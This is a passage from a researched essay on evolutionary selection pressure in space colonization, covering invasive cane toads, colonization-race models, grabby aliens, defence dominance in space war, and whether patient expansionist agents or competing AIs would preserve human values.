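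Dust and radiation limit speed. Once two competing groups reach that limit, they can improve their chances only by sending more seeds. Suppose each group owns 100 stars and they compete for another 200, divided in proportion to what each spends. Each does best to spend the equivalent of 50 stars, and they still split the prize equally. Both would be better off if they agreed to spend almost nothing. *Space races* predicts that the total energy spent on speed will be very small compared with the resources within reach, but makes an exception for contests like this.

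### Cane toads and beetles

Biologists have observed frontier selection in animals. In 1935 people brought cane toads from Hawaii to north-eastern Australia to control insect pests, and the toads have been spreading since. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. As the toads crossed tropical Australia, the distance they moved rose from about 20 to 200 metres a day, and the invasion front sped up from less than 15 kilometres a year to more than 50.

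The main explanation is spatial sorting. Only the toads that travel furthest reach the edge, so they breed with one another, and their young start from there. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* reports that young toads raised in the laboratory inherit their parents' rate of travel. Toads seem to have first stopped returning to the same shelter and later started moving further each night.

An expanding edge does not always have this effect. Toads spreading south along Australia's east coast advanced less than 10 kilometres a year and did not start travelling further each day, probably because the nights were cool. Toads in Hawaii, where suitable habitat is patchy, also stayed sedentary. Speed is also not the only trait under selection in the north-west. *Similar Habitat Gradients Across Native and Invasive Ranges Elicit Divergent Evolutionary Responses* notes that the toads there also had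 to cope with new, arid surroundings. According to *It is lonely at the front*, their legs became relatively shorter during the invasion and then longer again at the front.

Laboratory experiments separate the effects of sorting from those of a new environment. Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, let flour beetles spread along rows of connected boxes. In some rows they shuffled the beetles every generation, so that fast ones could not collect at the edge. Over eight generations, the unshuffled populations spread 6 per cent faster than the shuffled ones. When uncrowded, descendants of beetles from the edge also dispersed 92 per cent more than descendants of beetles from the core.

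In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) did much the same with bean beetles, and the unshuffled ones spread 8.9 per cent further in ten generations. Their speeds also varied 41 times as much between populations, and the two slowest populations were unshuffled. Ochocki and Miller suspect this is because only one or two beetles often founded the settlement at the edge, so whatever traits they happened to have could spread with the front. A space frontier founded by single seeds might be just as prone to such accidents, unless colonists could copy their traits exactly.

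Evolving to spread faster may also reduce reproduction. The flour beetles from the edge had a growth rate 9.9 per cent lower than that of the shuffled beetles, though the bean beetles showed no such loss. Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected more than 1,200 toads and found that those with longer legs had smaller reproductive organs for their size. But leg length explained less than 2 per cent of the variation.

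Fast toads may also be more prone to spinal arthritis. Two research teams had disagreed about whether rapid travel or a hot climate caused it. They reanalysed the data together in *Spinal arthritis in invasive cane toads is linked to rate of dispersal* (Brown, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) and reported that both teams were partly right. Arthritis was more common in populations founded by faster toads, in the tropics and in larger animals.

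Within three years, less mobile toads had replaced those built for travel at Kelehear and Shine's site. Hanson's colonists, unlike toads, can defend their territory (an oasis) against later arrivals, so traits from the frontier could last much longer in the interior, provided some of the front-runners stayed there.

### Whether the pressure reaches beyond the borders

Unlike toads, colonists might agree to slow down. When Hanson announced the 1998 paper on a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that colonists with a common ancestry could enforce property rights among themselves. Hanson replied that anyone who slipped ahead would be very hard to catch, because the resources needed would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Even colonists in an orderly region would have to worry about falling behind their neighbours.

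Dai answered that this pressure would apply only at the borders between regions. Each region could concentrate its resources there and leave its interior relatively untouched, which might explain why nobody has noticed a colonization wave. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to model it to be sure.

Simple geometry supports part of each argument. Suppose a region advances along a flat front, and its neighbours on both sides advance 1 per cent faster. The neighbours also spread sideways into the empty space ahead of the region, and each takes about 14 light years of its frontier for every 100 light years the region advances. If the region starts out 1,000 light years wide, its neighbours will cut it off after it has advanced about 3,500 light years. It will then have no new space to expand into, but it will keep everything it has settled,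 so the pressure for speed will not extend to its interior.

The region could prevent this by keeping fast settlements along its borders and letting everyone else expand slowly. It would then depend on the border settlers not to claim the empty space in the middle. Hanson's 2008 chapter describes a similar arrangement, in which "threads" of cooperating colonies keep outsiders away and avoid sending seeds to the same oasis. This would reduce waste within each thread, but the threads would still compete, and the faster ones would gradually take over more of the frontier.

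## Limits on frontier selection and models of expanding civilizations

Selection for speed threatens a colonist's other values only if acting on them slows the colonist down. Carl Shulman has argued that it need hardly do so, which is the strategy-stealing assumption applied to space. Two civilizations might start settling an empty universe from neighbouring stars at about the same time, one wanting to fill it with people leading happy lives and the other wanting only to spread. Shulman expects them to be almost equally competitive, because the first can race as hard as the second and create happy lives afterwards.

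### Racing first and building later

Creating happy lives can wait, unlike feeding today's hungry children, so the welfare-minded colonists could put nearly everything into speed until they reached the furthest galaxies. Their probes would need instructions to switch to creating happy lives at that point, but a self-copying probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and factory designs. Shulman guesses that the extra instructions would add about a billionth to this information. Because information is a small part of a probe's mass, the instructions might add only a trillionth to its travel time. Over 10 billion light years, the welfare-minded colonists would fall 0.01 light years behind, or less than four days' travel at light speed.

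The figures in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) make this guess reasonable. One of the probes it describes weighs 5 kilograms and would need no more than a few grams of data. Increasing the mass of 3 grams of data by a billionth would increase the probe's mass by less than a trillionth.

A slower group also loses ground at its sides, where faster neighbours spread into the empty space ahead of it. The table gives both losses for a flat frontier that advances 10 billion light years.

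| How much slower | Distance behind | Frontier lost on each side |
|---|---|---|
| A trillionth | 0.01 light years | 14,000 light years |
| A billionth | 10 light years | 450,000 light years |
| A millionth | 10,000 light years | 14 million light years |
| 1 per cent | 100 million light years | 1.4 billion light years |

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide, while an expanding frontier could grow to billions of light years wide, so a handicap of a millionth would hardly matter. A handicap of 1 per cent would matter a great deal, and colonists could easily incur one if their values affected more than their software, for instance if they insisted on sending living people or refused to dismantle planets that might harbour life.

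The race to claim galaxies has to end, because the universe is expanding and galaxies beyond some billions of light years recede too fast for any probe to reach. If the supply of unclaimed galaxies were endless, even an advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the race. The limit helps patient planners like the lighthouse fund, because once nothing is left to claim, they can spend without giving up territory. The welfare-minded colonists might burn some of the first stars they reached to expand faster, but they would have no reason to burn the last ones.

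The instructions must also survive billions of years of copying. Living things accumulate mutations, but a computer can compare several copies of a file and correct the differences. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. This protects a goal from accidental changes, but a colony that improves its probes will write new software for them and could drop the original goal.

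In a comment, Hanson accepted much of the argument, agreeing that colonists who controlled a large part of the early frontier could end up with much of whatever the race left unburned. But they would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for their own purposes only once it had fallen too far behind to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. This is a good answer if designers can make an AI's goals last, but they cannot yet do so reliably even for a single long task.

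Other commenters asked who would pay for the extra instructions, since probes that only spread would be simpler to build. Shulman thought the instructions would make it easier to raise money, because launching the first probes would take an enormous effort and few people would support a project that produced nothing but more probes.

### Direct launches to distant galaxies

Hanson's 1998 model assumes short hops from one oasis to the next. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that colonists could instead launch probes from the solar system directly to every reachable galaxy. Because the space between galaxies is so empty, the main drawback of a longer flight is the extra travel time.

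In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector powers more mining, so the work speeds up, and on their assumptions it takes about 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, then fire the probes, which need rockets only to slow down at their destination. The table assumes each probe delivers a 30-gram machine.

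| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Furthest reach (light years) | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the machine weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy would take about 940 to 11,400 years. The plan is more sensitive to dust than to the machine's mass, because a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed could explode if it hit a speck. To allow for this, Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending 40 such probes to each galaxy, but if large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

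On arrival, each probe would build collectors and launch probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations would be enough to settle every reachable star. Selection would therefore have few generations in which to act. Suppose 1 per cent of colonies have a trait that gives them 1 per cent more successors in each generation. After two generations, these colonies would make up only 1.02 per cent of the total. If colonists instead moved in hops of 20 light years, they would make up half the total after about 460 generations, when the frontier had advanced only 9,200 light years.

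Competition might reintroduce many generations into the expansion. In one alternative plan, probes gather matter and copy themselves in flight, carrying whole societies that improve their craft on the way. Many generations would pass during the flight, and the fastest societies would reach new resources first. If a fleet of these probes set out 10,000 years after a dormant probe and flew at the same speed, the dormant probe could settle at most about 4 per cent of a galaxy the size of the Milky Way before the fleet reached all of it at once. However, a probe must accelerate any matter it gathers to its own speed, which takes a great deal of energy.

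Occasional stops are easier to justify. As *Space races* explains, the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half of light speed could travel 86 per cent further if it stopped every billion years to relaunch itself. But one generation every billion years would allow few rounds of selection.

Even if expansion takes only a few generations, groups can still compete before the launch. In the simplest case in *Space races*, two groups set out from the same place and can see each other's plans. The richer group sends a probe to every target the poorer one has chosen and uses its extra resources to make each probe faster, so the poorer group gets nothing. The poorer group's best hope is to launch early in secret or to concentrate on a few targets that its rival has not guessed. The richer group loses this advantage if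 both can reach the maximum practical speed.

A single contest like this could matter more than millions of years of later selection. It would favour whoever had the most energy when long flights became possible, not necessarily whoever was richest on Earth. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a country far behind the leading economy could overtake it by building solar collectors in space first. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, most of Mercury's mass would be removed in the last four of the 31 years, so a lead of a few years could be very hard to close.

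### Whether the first owners could keep their stars

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that under defence dominance, the winners of that contest might keep their territory for good. The first owners of a star system might sell it or give it away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. He thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to accelerate technological progress, because launching the probes would take so little energy.

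Early selection would then matter more and later selection less. Much would also depend on how stars are allocated. Suppose the Ashes are the richest family, the Birches the largest, and the Cedars the fastest to claim land. An auction would favour the Ashes, equal shares per person would favour the Birches, and a first-come, first-served rule would favour the Cedars. The rule could turn an advantage that might have been temporary into billions of years of ownership.

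Even if borders were fixed, the values inside them could still change, because impatient owners could sell to patient ones and new generations could disagree with their parents. MacAskill expects other technologies to reduce this kind of change, since rulers might live indefinitely, design their successors' preferences, or have an AI enforce a constitution.

The physical case for defence rests mainly on distance. The podcast host Rob Wiblin explains it using Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. The attacker could fire enormous lasers without giving the defender any warning, but it would see its targets as they were 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit. But a habitat that changed its velocity by 1 kilometre a second in a random direction could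 be anywhere within about 17 light years of its expected position when the beam arrived.

Projectiles could steer towards a moving target, but they give the defender time to react. At 90 per cent of light speed, a projectile would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and a small push would be enough to make it miss. A speed of 99.99 per cent would cut the warning to about 250 years but would take about 54 times the energy. Invasion ships would also have to brake, which would make them visible for thousands of years.

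These delays are much shorter between neighbouring stars. If the two sides were 10 light years apart, the attacker's information would be 20 years out of date when its laser beam arrived. The same habitat would be within about 630 million kilometres of its predicted position, roughly four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is still a large volume to search, but the defenders would have only 13 months' warning of a projectile travelling at 90 per cent of light speed. Millidge's analysis therefore supports stable borders between galaxies better than it supports MacAskill's suggestion that every star system might be secure.

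Defenders could also make conquest unprofitable. *Space races* assumes that nobody can profitably seize claimed resources, because the owner could destroy them first. Suppose a system holds 100 units of resources and an attack uses 20. If the defenders burn 90 units before they lose, the attacker uses 20 units to gain 10. The threat of revenge might also deter attackers. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) notes that habitats at the edge of a star system, or colony ships that had already left, could escape a first strike.

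### The case for the attacker

The greater the threat, the more a civilization must give up to defend itself. The most efficient way to use a star's energy is probably to surround it with collectors, but these are large and hard to move out of a laser's path. A civilization that feared attack might have to scatter its people and industry among small moving habitats, which would use energy less efficiently. Young colonies would be especially vulnerable because they would have had no time to scatter, so an attacker who struck during settlement might succeed even if mature civilizations were almost invulnerable.

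*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that, at the limits of technology, destructive power will defeat every defence. Its examples include self-copying machines that attack any civilization they find, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light. One group among millions might be enough to cause such a disaster. If a million independent star systems each had a one in a billion chance a year of starting one, the chance of at least one disaster would pass 50% after about 700 years.

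This argument is mainly about survival, and a weapon that destroys everything gives its users no territory. Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible. The calculation also assumes that each system is free to do as it likes, but settlers might send AI monitors with every expedition to prevent such experiments. Weapons that could destroy a target but leave its raw materials intact would matter more for selection, because aggressive colonists could use them to clear their neighbours' territory and then settle it.

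In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman makes a similar case about Earth orbit, arguing that advances in weapons, in moving equipment around in space and in tracking other countries' satellites give attackers an advantage. Goodman is writing about strategy for the United States Space Force, whose satellites are a fraction of a light second from the ground. The argument therefore has little bearing on war between stars, where an attack would have to cross light years. It may be more relevant to who would control the solar system when the first probes were ready to leave.

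### Civilizations that expand until they meet

The competitors discussed so far all come from one planet, but civilizations from elsewhere may also be spreading. Hanson and three co-authors modelled this in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Their "grabby" civilizations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only where they meet one another. No new grabby civilization can arise inside a region that another already holds.

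The model has three parameters. One is the power *n* in the rule for how the chance of a civilization appearing grows with time:

chance by time *t* ∝ *t*ⁿ

The rule comes from the idea that life must pass through several very unlikely steps, such as the origin of the first cell, before it can build a civilization. If there are six such steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance of completing them. Hanson and his co-authors estimate the number of steps from Earth's history. When a planet completes them all, the steps should on average be evenly spaced, with an equal interval between the last step and the end of the planet's habitability. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of a total of 5.4 billion, which suggests about four steps. Life may have taken about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. Hanson's team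 uses six as a middle value, with a plausible range from three to twelve.

Another parameter is how often grabby civilizations appear. Humanity might become one within about ten million years, so the paper treats the present date as a typical date for one to begin. It argues that this works even if humanity never expands, much as people could estimate a strange planet's gravity from how high they think they could jump.

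The remaining parameter is the speed at which grabby civilizations expand. If they expanded slowly, astronomers should be able to see some of their regions as large, altered patches of sky. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they reach an observer soon after the first light from their region does, so few observers see them before they arrive. Since astronomers have seen no such patches, the model implies that grabby civilizations expand very fast.

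With these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The physicist S. Jay Olson had earlier estimated the speed and frequency of expanding civilizations in much the same way, but with a more complicated account of when they arise. In a 2015 paper, Olson also worked out how these civilizations would affect the universe as a whole if they turned matter into waste heat.

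Competition between such civilizations would favour expansion very strongly. Suppose 10,000 civilizations arise and all but one stay at home. If that one settles 100,000 galaxies, almost every inhabited star will belong to an expansionist civilization. But this is a single round of selection, and because the civilizations do not descend from one another, it cannot make each generation more expansionist than the last.

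A civilization's expansion is also weak evidence of what it ultimately wants. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization with no use for other galaxies might send probes to all of them to stop anyone else from misusing them. Judged only by how far it had spread, such a civilization would look as expansionist as any other.

The model provides no independent evidence of frontier selection within a civilization. The paper defends its assumption of steady expansion partly by noting that behaviour that helps groups colonise new places has often spread among species, cultures and organisations on Earth. It also describes a civilization that stops to develop local resources before moving on, as the colonists in Hanson (1998) do. Direct launches would fit this description less well.

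### Criticisms of the grabby aliens model

A simpler explanation of the empty sky is that life, or intelligent life, is extremely rare. Armstrong and Sandberg think their results weaken this explanation. Civilizations that began launching probes five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed could have reached Earth from 388 million galaxies. The expected number of such civilizations in those galaxies is below one only if the chance of one arising in a given galaxy by then was less than about one in 388 million. But nobody knows how likely life is to begin, and the chance could be far smaller than that.

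Hanson and his co-authors mainly want to explain why humanity appeared so early. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years. If a civilization can arise only after several hard steps, most should arise around such stars in the distant future, and humanity would be among the first 1 per cent. Grabby civilizations would explain this because they would eventually fill the universe, leaving no empty regions where later civilizations could arise. Rarity alone does not explain why humanity is early, because it makes civilizations less common at every date.

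The puzzle largely disappears if small stars are unsuitable for advanced life, perhaps because their flares damage nearby planets. The authors calculate that if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years and there are six hard steps, humanity could be as late as the first 10 or 11 per cent, which would be only mildly surprising. They reply that advanced life might arise very differently from life on Earth, for example on ocean worlds, where many of these problems hardly matter. With only one known example of life, it is hard to choose between the two explanations.

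The speed estimate is open to a different objection. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without producing signs visible from far away, so an empty-looking sky would be weak evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and co-authors consider a similar case and predict that, if the changes are subtle and expansion is slower, astronomers could find long circular arcs in the sky along the borders of settled regions.

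The largest effect of such neighbours on humanity's descendants might be to end their expansion sooner. Even 30 million galaxies is less than 1 per cent of the number within reach at 99 per cent of light speed. A smaller territory would leave less room for frontier selection, although each civilization would have more reason to expand quickly before its neighbours arrived.

### When space would strengthen the pressure

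Space colonization would intensify selection if colonists moved in short hops, redesigned their probes at each stop, and could claim a star only by reaching it. Small differences in speed would then compound over many generations. Easy conquest would make this worse, because the fastest colonists could return and seize what slower groups had settled behind them.

The selection pressure would fade if colonists launched directly to distant galaxies, kept their goals intact and could defend what they claimed. Secure goals would also make short hops less dangerous, since Shulman's patient colonists could keep up with the locusts until the race ended. Direct launches would help even if goals were insecure, because there would be few handovers at which goals could change.

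These conditions are partly a matter of choice. A united civilization could send slow, dormant probes and agree in advance on who would own which stars. Rivals would have more reason to launch early, redesign their probes in flight and ignore one another's claims. Agreeing before launch would be safest. A later message could overtake a probe, but *Space races* warns that nobody could enforce an agreement over such distances.

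## Whether dominance by patient expansionists would destroy what humans value

If patient or fast-spreading agents ended up with most of the stars, the effect on human values would depend on what they wanted the stars for. The lighthouse fund and the growth fund described earlier were equally rich after 200 years, and nobody could have distinguished them by their accounts. The lighthouse fund later builds lighthouses, while the growth fund keeps growing.

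The winners may be patient but still want something besides growth, such as happy lives, knowledge or paperclips. Human values can survive this outcome if enough of the winners hold them, because waiting to use resources does not change what the resources are for. If the winners want only growth, nobody with power would have any other reason to use resources, so the things people value would exist only where they helped someone expand.

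Human values could survive even if humans did none of the work. Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children need the guard to be competent, but the guard doesn't have to love the children. Similarly, AIs could do every job, and wages could fall to subsistence, while the owners of capital still used it for human purposes. If the owners were instead equally patient AIs that wanted paperclips, they would fill the universe with paperclips.

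### What patient people want

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argues that selection favours patience, not selfishness. Someone who wants a happy population in a thousand years has as much reason to gather resources now as someone who wants to fill the world with copies of themselves. People who care mainly about their own near future have less reason to, so their influence shrinks. This leaves humanity's wishes for the long term, which Christiano thinks are mostly altruistic. He expects a compromise among those wishes to be, by his own values, perhaps ten times worse than the future he would choose, but probably not a thousand times worse.

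Christiano also thinks altruists would produce most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources. If altruists, because they are trying to do good, produce 1,000 units of it from each unit of resources and everyone else produces one, altruists produce 91 per cent of all the good. But the world still contains only about 1 per cent of the good it would contain if altruists controlled all the resources.

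Christiano gives two reasons why selection has not favoured altruists in this way so far. Animals and most organisations do not plan backwards from a distant goal, so the ones that expand are mainly those that like expanding. Parents and founders also cannot pass on their values accurately. Machines might remove both obstacles. A commenter objected that agents with stable, human values might be too inefficient to survive until then. Christiano replied that he expected people to manage the transition, with a probability between 50 and 90 per cent.

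A different problem is that fanatics can be patient too. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models a population with a few patient altruists, even fewer patient fanatics, and a majority who care mostly about the near term. In one illustration, the altruists' ideas spread 50 per cent faster than the majority's and the fanatics' spread 80 per cent faster. Crawford's equation gives these shares of the population:

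| Periods | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

For the first eight periods, an altruist would have good reason to think the future was going well. If the two patient groups had spread equally fast, the altruists would have ended up with 83 per cent of the population. Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster forever, but thinks it equally implausible that altruists would always stay ahead of every such group. Fanatics may also need fewer followers, because they are more willing to seize power by force.

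### How competition could remove what people value

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition could produce a rich and sophisticated civilization with little or nothing of value in it. Bostrom uses them to argue against confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, but does not predict either.

In the first scenario, uploaded people outsource skills they used to have. One stops doing arithmetic because a specialised program does it more cheaply, then hires other programs to choose its words and manage its life. Uploads who keep these abilities are gradually outcompeted. Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only components that trade with one another. If none of the components is conscious, nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. In the second scenario, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on repetitive work, because humour, art and friendship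 no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as advertisements, as the peacock's tail does. Minds that copy themselves have no mates to impress, and an auditor could inspect them directly. Even today, banks judge borrowers by their financial records rather than by displays of wealth such as a Rolex. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs on the American north-west coast destroyed their own wealth.

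Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their pastimes "eudaemonic". They might die out, or they might survive without shrinking in number while their share of the world's wealth fell towards zero. Bostrom considers the second result a disaster too, because the winners would use up resources that could have supported better lives. But a falling share does not always mean fewer resources. If mindless machines made the economy a hundred times larger and eudaemonic agents kept 10 per cent of it, they would have ten times as much as before. Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, however, the total can no longer grow, and any fall in their share leaves them with less.

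The best-known expression of this fear is Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which uses the name of an ancient god for the pressures that make people sacrifice what they care about to compete. In one of its parables, fish farmers all pollute the lake they share. Millidge summarises the worry about AI as the possibility that systems that copied themselves quickly could face Malthusian competition so severe that they lost every value that did not help them gain resources. Alexander hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition.

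Carlsmith thinks the essay does not properly distinguish competitions that everyone would rather stop from conflicts with agents who want only to grow. The fish farmers could agree to keep the lake clean, but no agreement would satisfy a farmer who wanted the water dirty.

### What a world of power maximisers might contain

Carlsmith thinks such agents would probably not be mindless, because they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit one another. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Nobody knows whether all such minds are conscious, and Bostrom's outsourcing scenario shows how intelligence might continue without them.

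Other good things look less secure. Pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, but Carlsmith is more doubtful about this than about consciousness. Good design might produce beauty, as it does in a gazelle, but missiles are also well designed and Carlsmith does not find them very beautiful. Allies would have reason to cooperate, but not to be kind to anyone too weak to help them. But the world need not be monotonous, since rivals might keep developing new strategies, as species do in an ecosystem.

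Carlsmith suggests that people might view a future dominated by patient expansionists as they view nature today, which some admire and others find appalling. He finds it plausible that unlimited competition would be very bad, and thinks this is reason enough not to simply allow it.

### Hanson's defence of competition

Hanson replied to Alexander that competition has shaped life on Earth for four billion years, and animals with brains for at least half a billion, without destroying everything of value. He believes that the lives of those animals, and of the roughly hundred billion humans so far, have on average been worth living. He sees no good reason to think competition is more likely to end conscious life than a single all-powerful AI, which might decay, destroy civilization or forbid it to expand. He would rather test solutions to particular problems on a small scale and let the successful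 ones spread.

Hanson also accepts that values will change. If our descendants communicated by text, lost interest in sound and mostly stopped caring about music, but enjoyed other arts, he would not think this terrible enough to justify a desperate gamble.

The historical record is weaker evidence than it seems. Only conscious beings can look back over their past, so any who do will find that competition produced consciousness, even if it rarely does. Bostrom makes a similar point about life's apparent progress. Past competitors also could not take their own minds apart and replace the parts that used the most resources. Hanson also forecasts much more than the loss of music. He expects our descendants eventually to value reproduction directly, after which their values would never need to change again. If they valued nothing else, they would be very close to Carlsmith's power maximisers.

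### Whether competition produces cooperation

In a December 2025 talk, Millidge argued that Malthusian competition can create the things people fear it would destroy. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in a largely uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism that uses more energy for one ability has less for others, and once a species becomes common, its rivals gain by specialising against it. Carlsmith likewise doubts that competitors form a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

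Plankton show that competition can produce variety, but the variety would be worth little to people if none of the competitors felt anything. Millidge's argument about human values is more relevant. A group that works together can defeat people who fight alone, so competition favoured affection and friendship. Anger and envy helped people punish cheats and stop anyone from becoming too powerful, while curiosity and play helped them explore. Other mammals have similar drives, which suggests that they are not peculiar to humans. Competing AIs might develop something like them, along with ideals such as justice and charity.

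Millidge says this happens only under certain conditions:

| Condition | What could undo it |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly similar power | One agent becomes stronger than all the others together |
| Both sides can gain from trade | Agents have single, opposed goals |
| Cheating is possible, but others can punish it | Perfect monitoring makes rules against cheating unnecessary |
| Agents meet repeatedly and remember | Agents meet only once |
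| Agents can communicate easily | Messages take too long to negotiate |
| Agents need simple moral rules | Agents can calculate exactly when cheating pays |

Large differences in wealth would threaten the first condition. Millidge stresses the difference between being stronger than any other agent and being stronger than all the others combined, but compound growth can take an agent from the first to the second. Suppose ten agents start equally rich, and one grows a percentage point faster than the rest each year. After about 14 years it is 15 per cent richer than any other, but the other nine can still easily restrain it together. After about 220 years it is as rich as all nine combined. With a lead of 19 points, as between the AIs with discount rates of 1 and 20 per cent in an earlier example, it would match their combined wealth in less than 12 years.

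Patience has a more mixed effect. Suppose two agents each gain 3 in every round in which both are honest and 1 when both cheat, while an agent that cheats an honest partner gains 5. If both cheat in every round after one betrayal, an agent does better by staying honest only if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Patient agents therefore cooperate more easily with one another than with impatient agents. But a patient agent that expects to outgrow its partner may cooperate only until it can safely take everything.

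Of the things humans value, cooperation between the winners and everyone else is the most likely to be lost. If selection left a few hundred patient owners with similar wealth, they could still need allies, keep promises and punish cheats. Humans with a ten-thousandth of the wealth would have little to offer them. Trade would not solve this, because goods go to whoever can pay. Carlsmith notes that an AI that wanted staples and another that wanted paperclips could make excellent deals without benefiting any conscious being.

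### Where the 20 per cent estimate comes from

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that letting power maximisers compete freely would cost about 20 per cent of the future's value. The estimate follows almost entirely from the commenter's 80 per cent credence in defence dominance. The general calculation is:

expected loss = *p* × *L*_d + (1 − *p*) × *L*_o

Here *p* is the probability of defence dominance, *L*_d is the share of value lost if it holds, and *L*_o is the share lost if it does not. To reach 20 per cent from a credence of 80 per cent, the simplest assumption is that nothing is lost in the first case and everything in the second. Other assumptions give very different answers:

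| Credence in defence dominance | Loss if it holds | Loss if it fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 30% | 100% | 44% |
| 80% | 0% | 50% | 10% |

The third row may be more realistic than the first, because defence dominance protects only stars that someone already holds, and power maximisers could reach some unclaimed ones first. The last row allows for Carlsmith's suggestion that a world of power maximisers might contain something worthwhile.

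The commenter based the 80 per cent on the view that distance makes attacks in space slow and resource-intensive, so whoever arrives first can defend a place with few resources. But the commenter conceded that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets, and gave no calculation. The figure also leaves out vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of space, which the commenter thought about 40 per cent likely to be possible. If that risk were independent of the first and nobody could prevent it, the expected loss would rise from 20 to 52 per cent. The estimate is best read as one person's opinion about war in space, converted into a loss of value by a simple rule.

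### Three conditions that could stop the selection

Defence dominance is one of three conditions that Assadi thinks could keep competition from determining the future. The others are a world government and strong coordination among many separate powers. Assadi uses them to set a minimum for the probability of an evolutionary future, the kind that almost no one would have chosen:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

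Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who thinks the three conditions have a 70, 60 and 50 per cent chance of failing should put the chance of an unchosen future at 21 per cent or more. For someone 80 per cent confident that each condition holds, the minimum is 0.8 per cent. The chance could be much higher, because the conditions make it possible to stop the selection but do not guarantee that anyone will. Assadi also leaves open whether an unchosen future would be bad.

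A world government could permanently stop the selection only if it lasted. If it collapsed after a million years, it would have governed for only a tiny part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic government, an AI or a shared, self-enforcing moral code. It could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds, while still using the cheap machines where they were most useful. A country that tried this alone would fall behind. If its subsidies slowed its growth by half a percentage point a year, then after 500 years it would have about 8 per cent of the wealth it would have had without them.

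Bostrom doubts that private spending could preserve what humans value. Everyone might want conscious beings to exist in a million years, yet each person's contribution would make so little difference that few would pay. Strong competitors might also rob the eudaemonic agents, and those agents' values could change over time.

Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones, and the fishers watched one another. Rival powers would find it harder to check that everyone was keeping an agreement. Assadi discusses the idea that they could jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but illustrates the danger with a 2015 contest to write nuclear inspection software that appeared to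 work correctly but secretly gave false results. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. The sea once protected the Andaman Islanders in this way, and some of them still live by hunting and gathering. Communities might have to compete hard until they were that safe, and Assadi doubts that people would give up so much now for such a distant benefit.

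### The dangers of the control required

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require powers to hold back power maximisers, but he finds those powers frightening. He compares using them to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. An authority that destroys possible rivals before they grow may destroy better successors along with dangerous ones.

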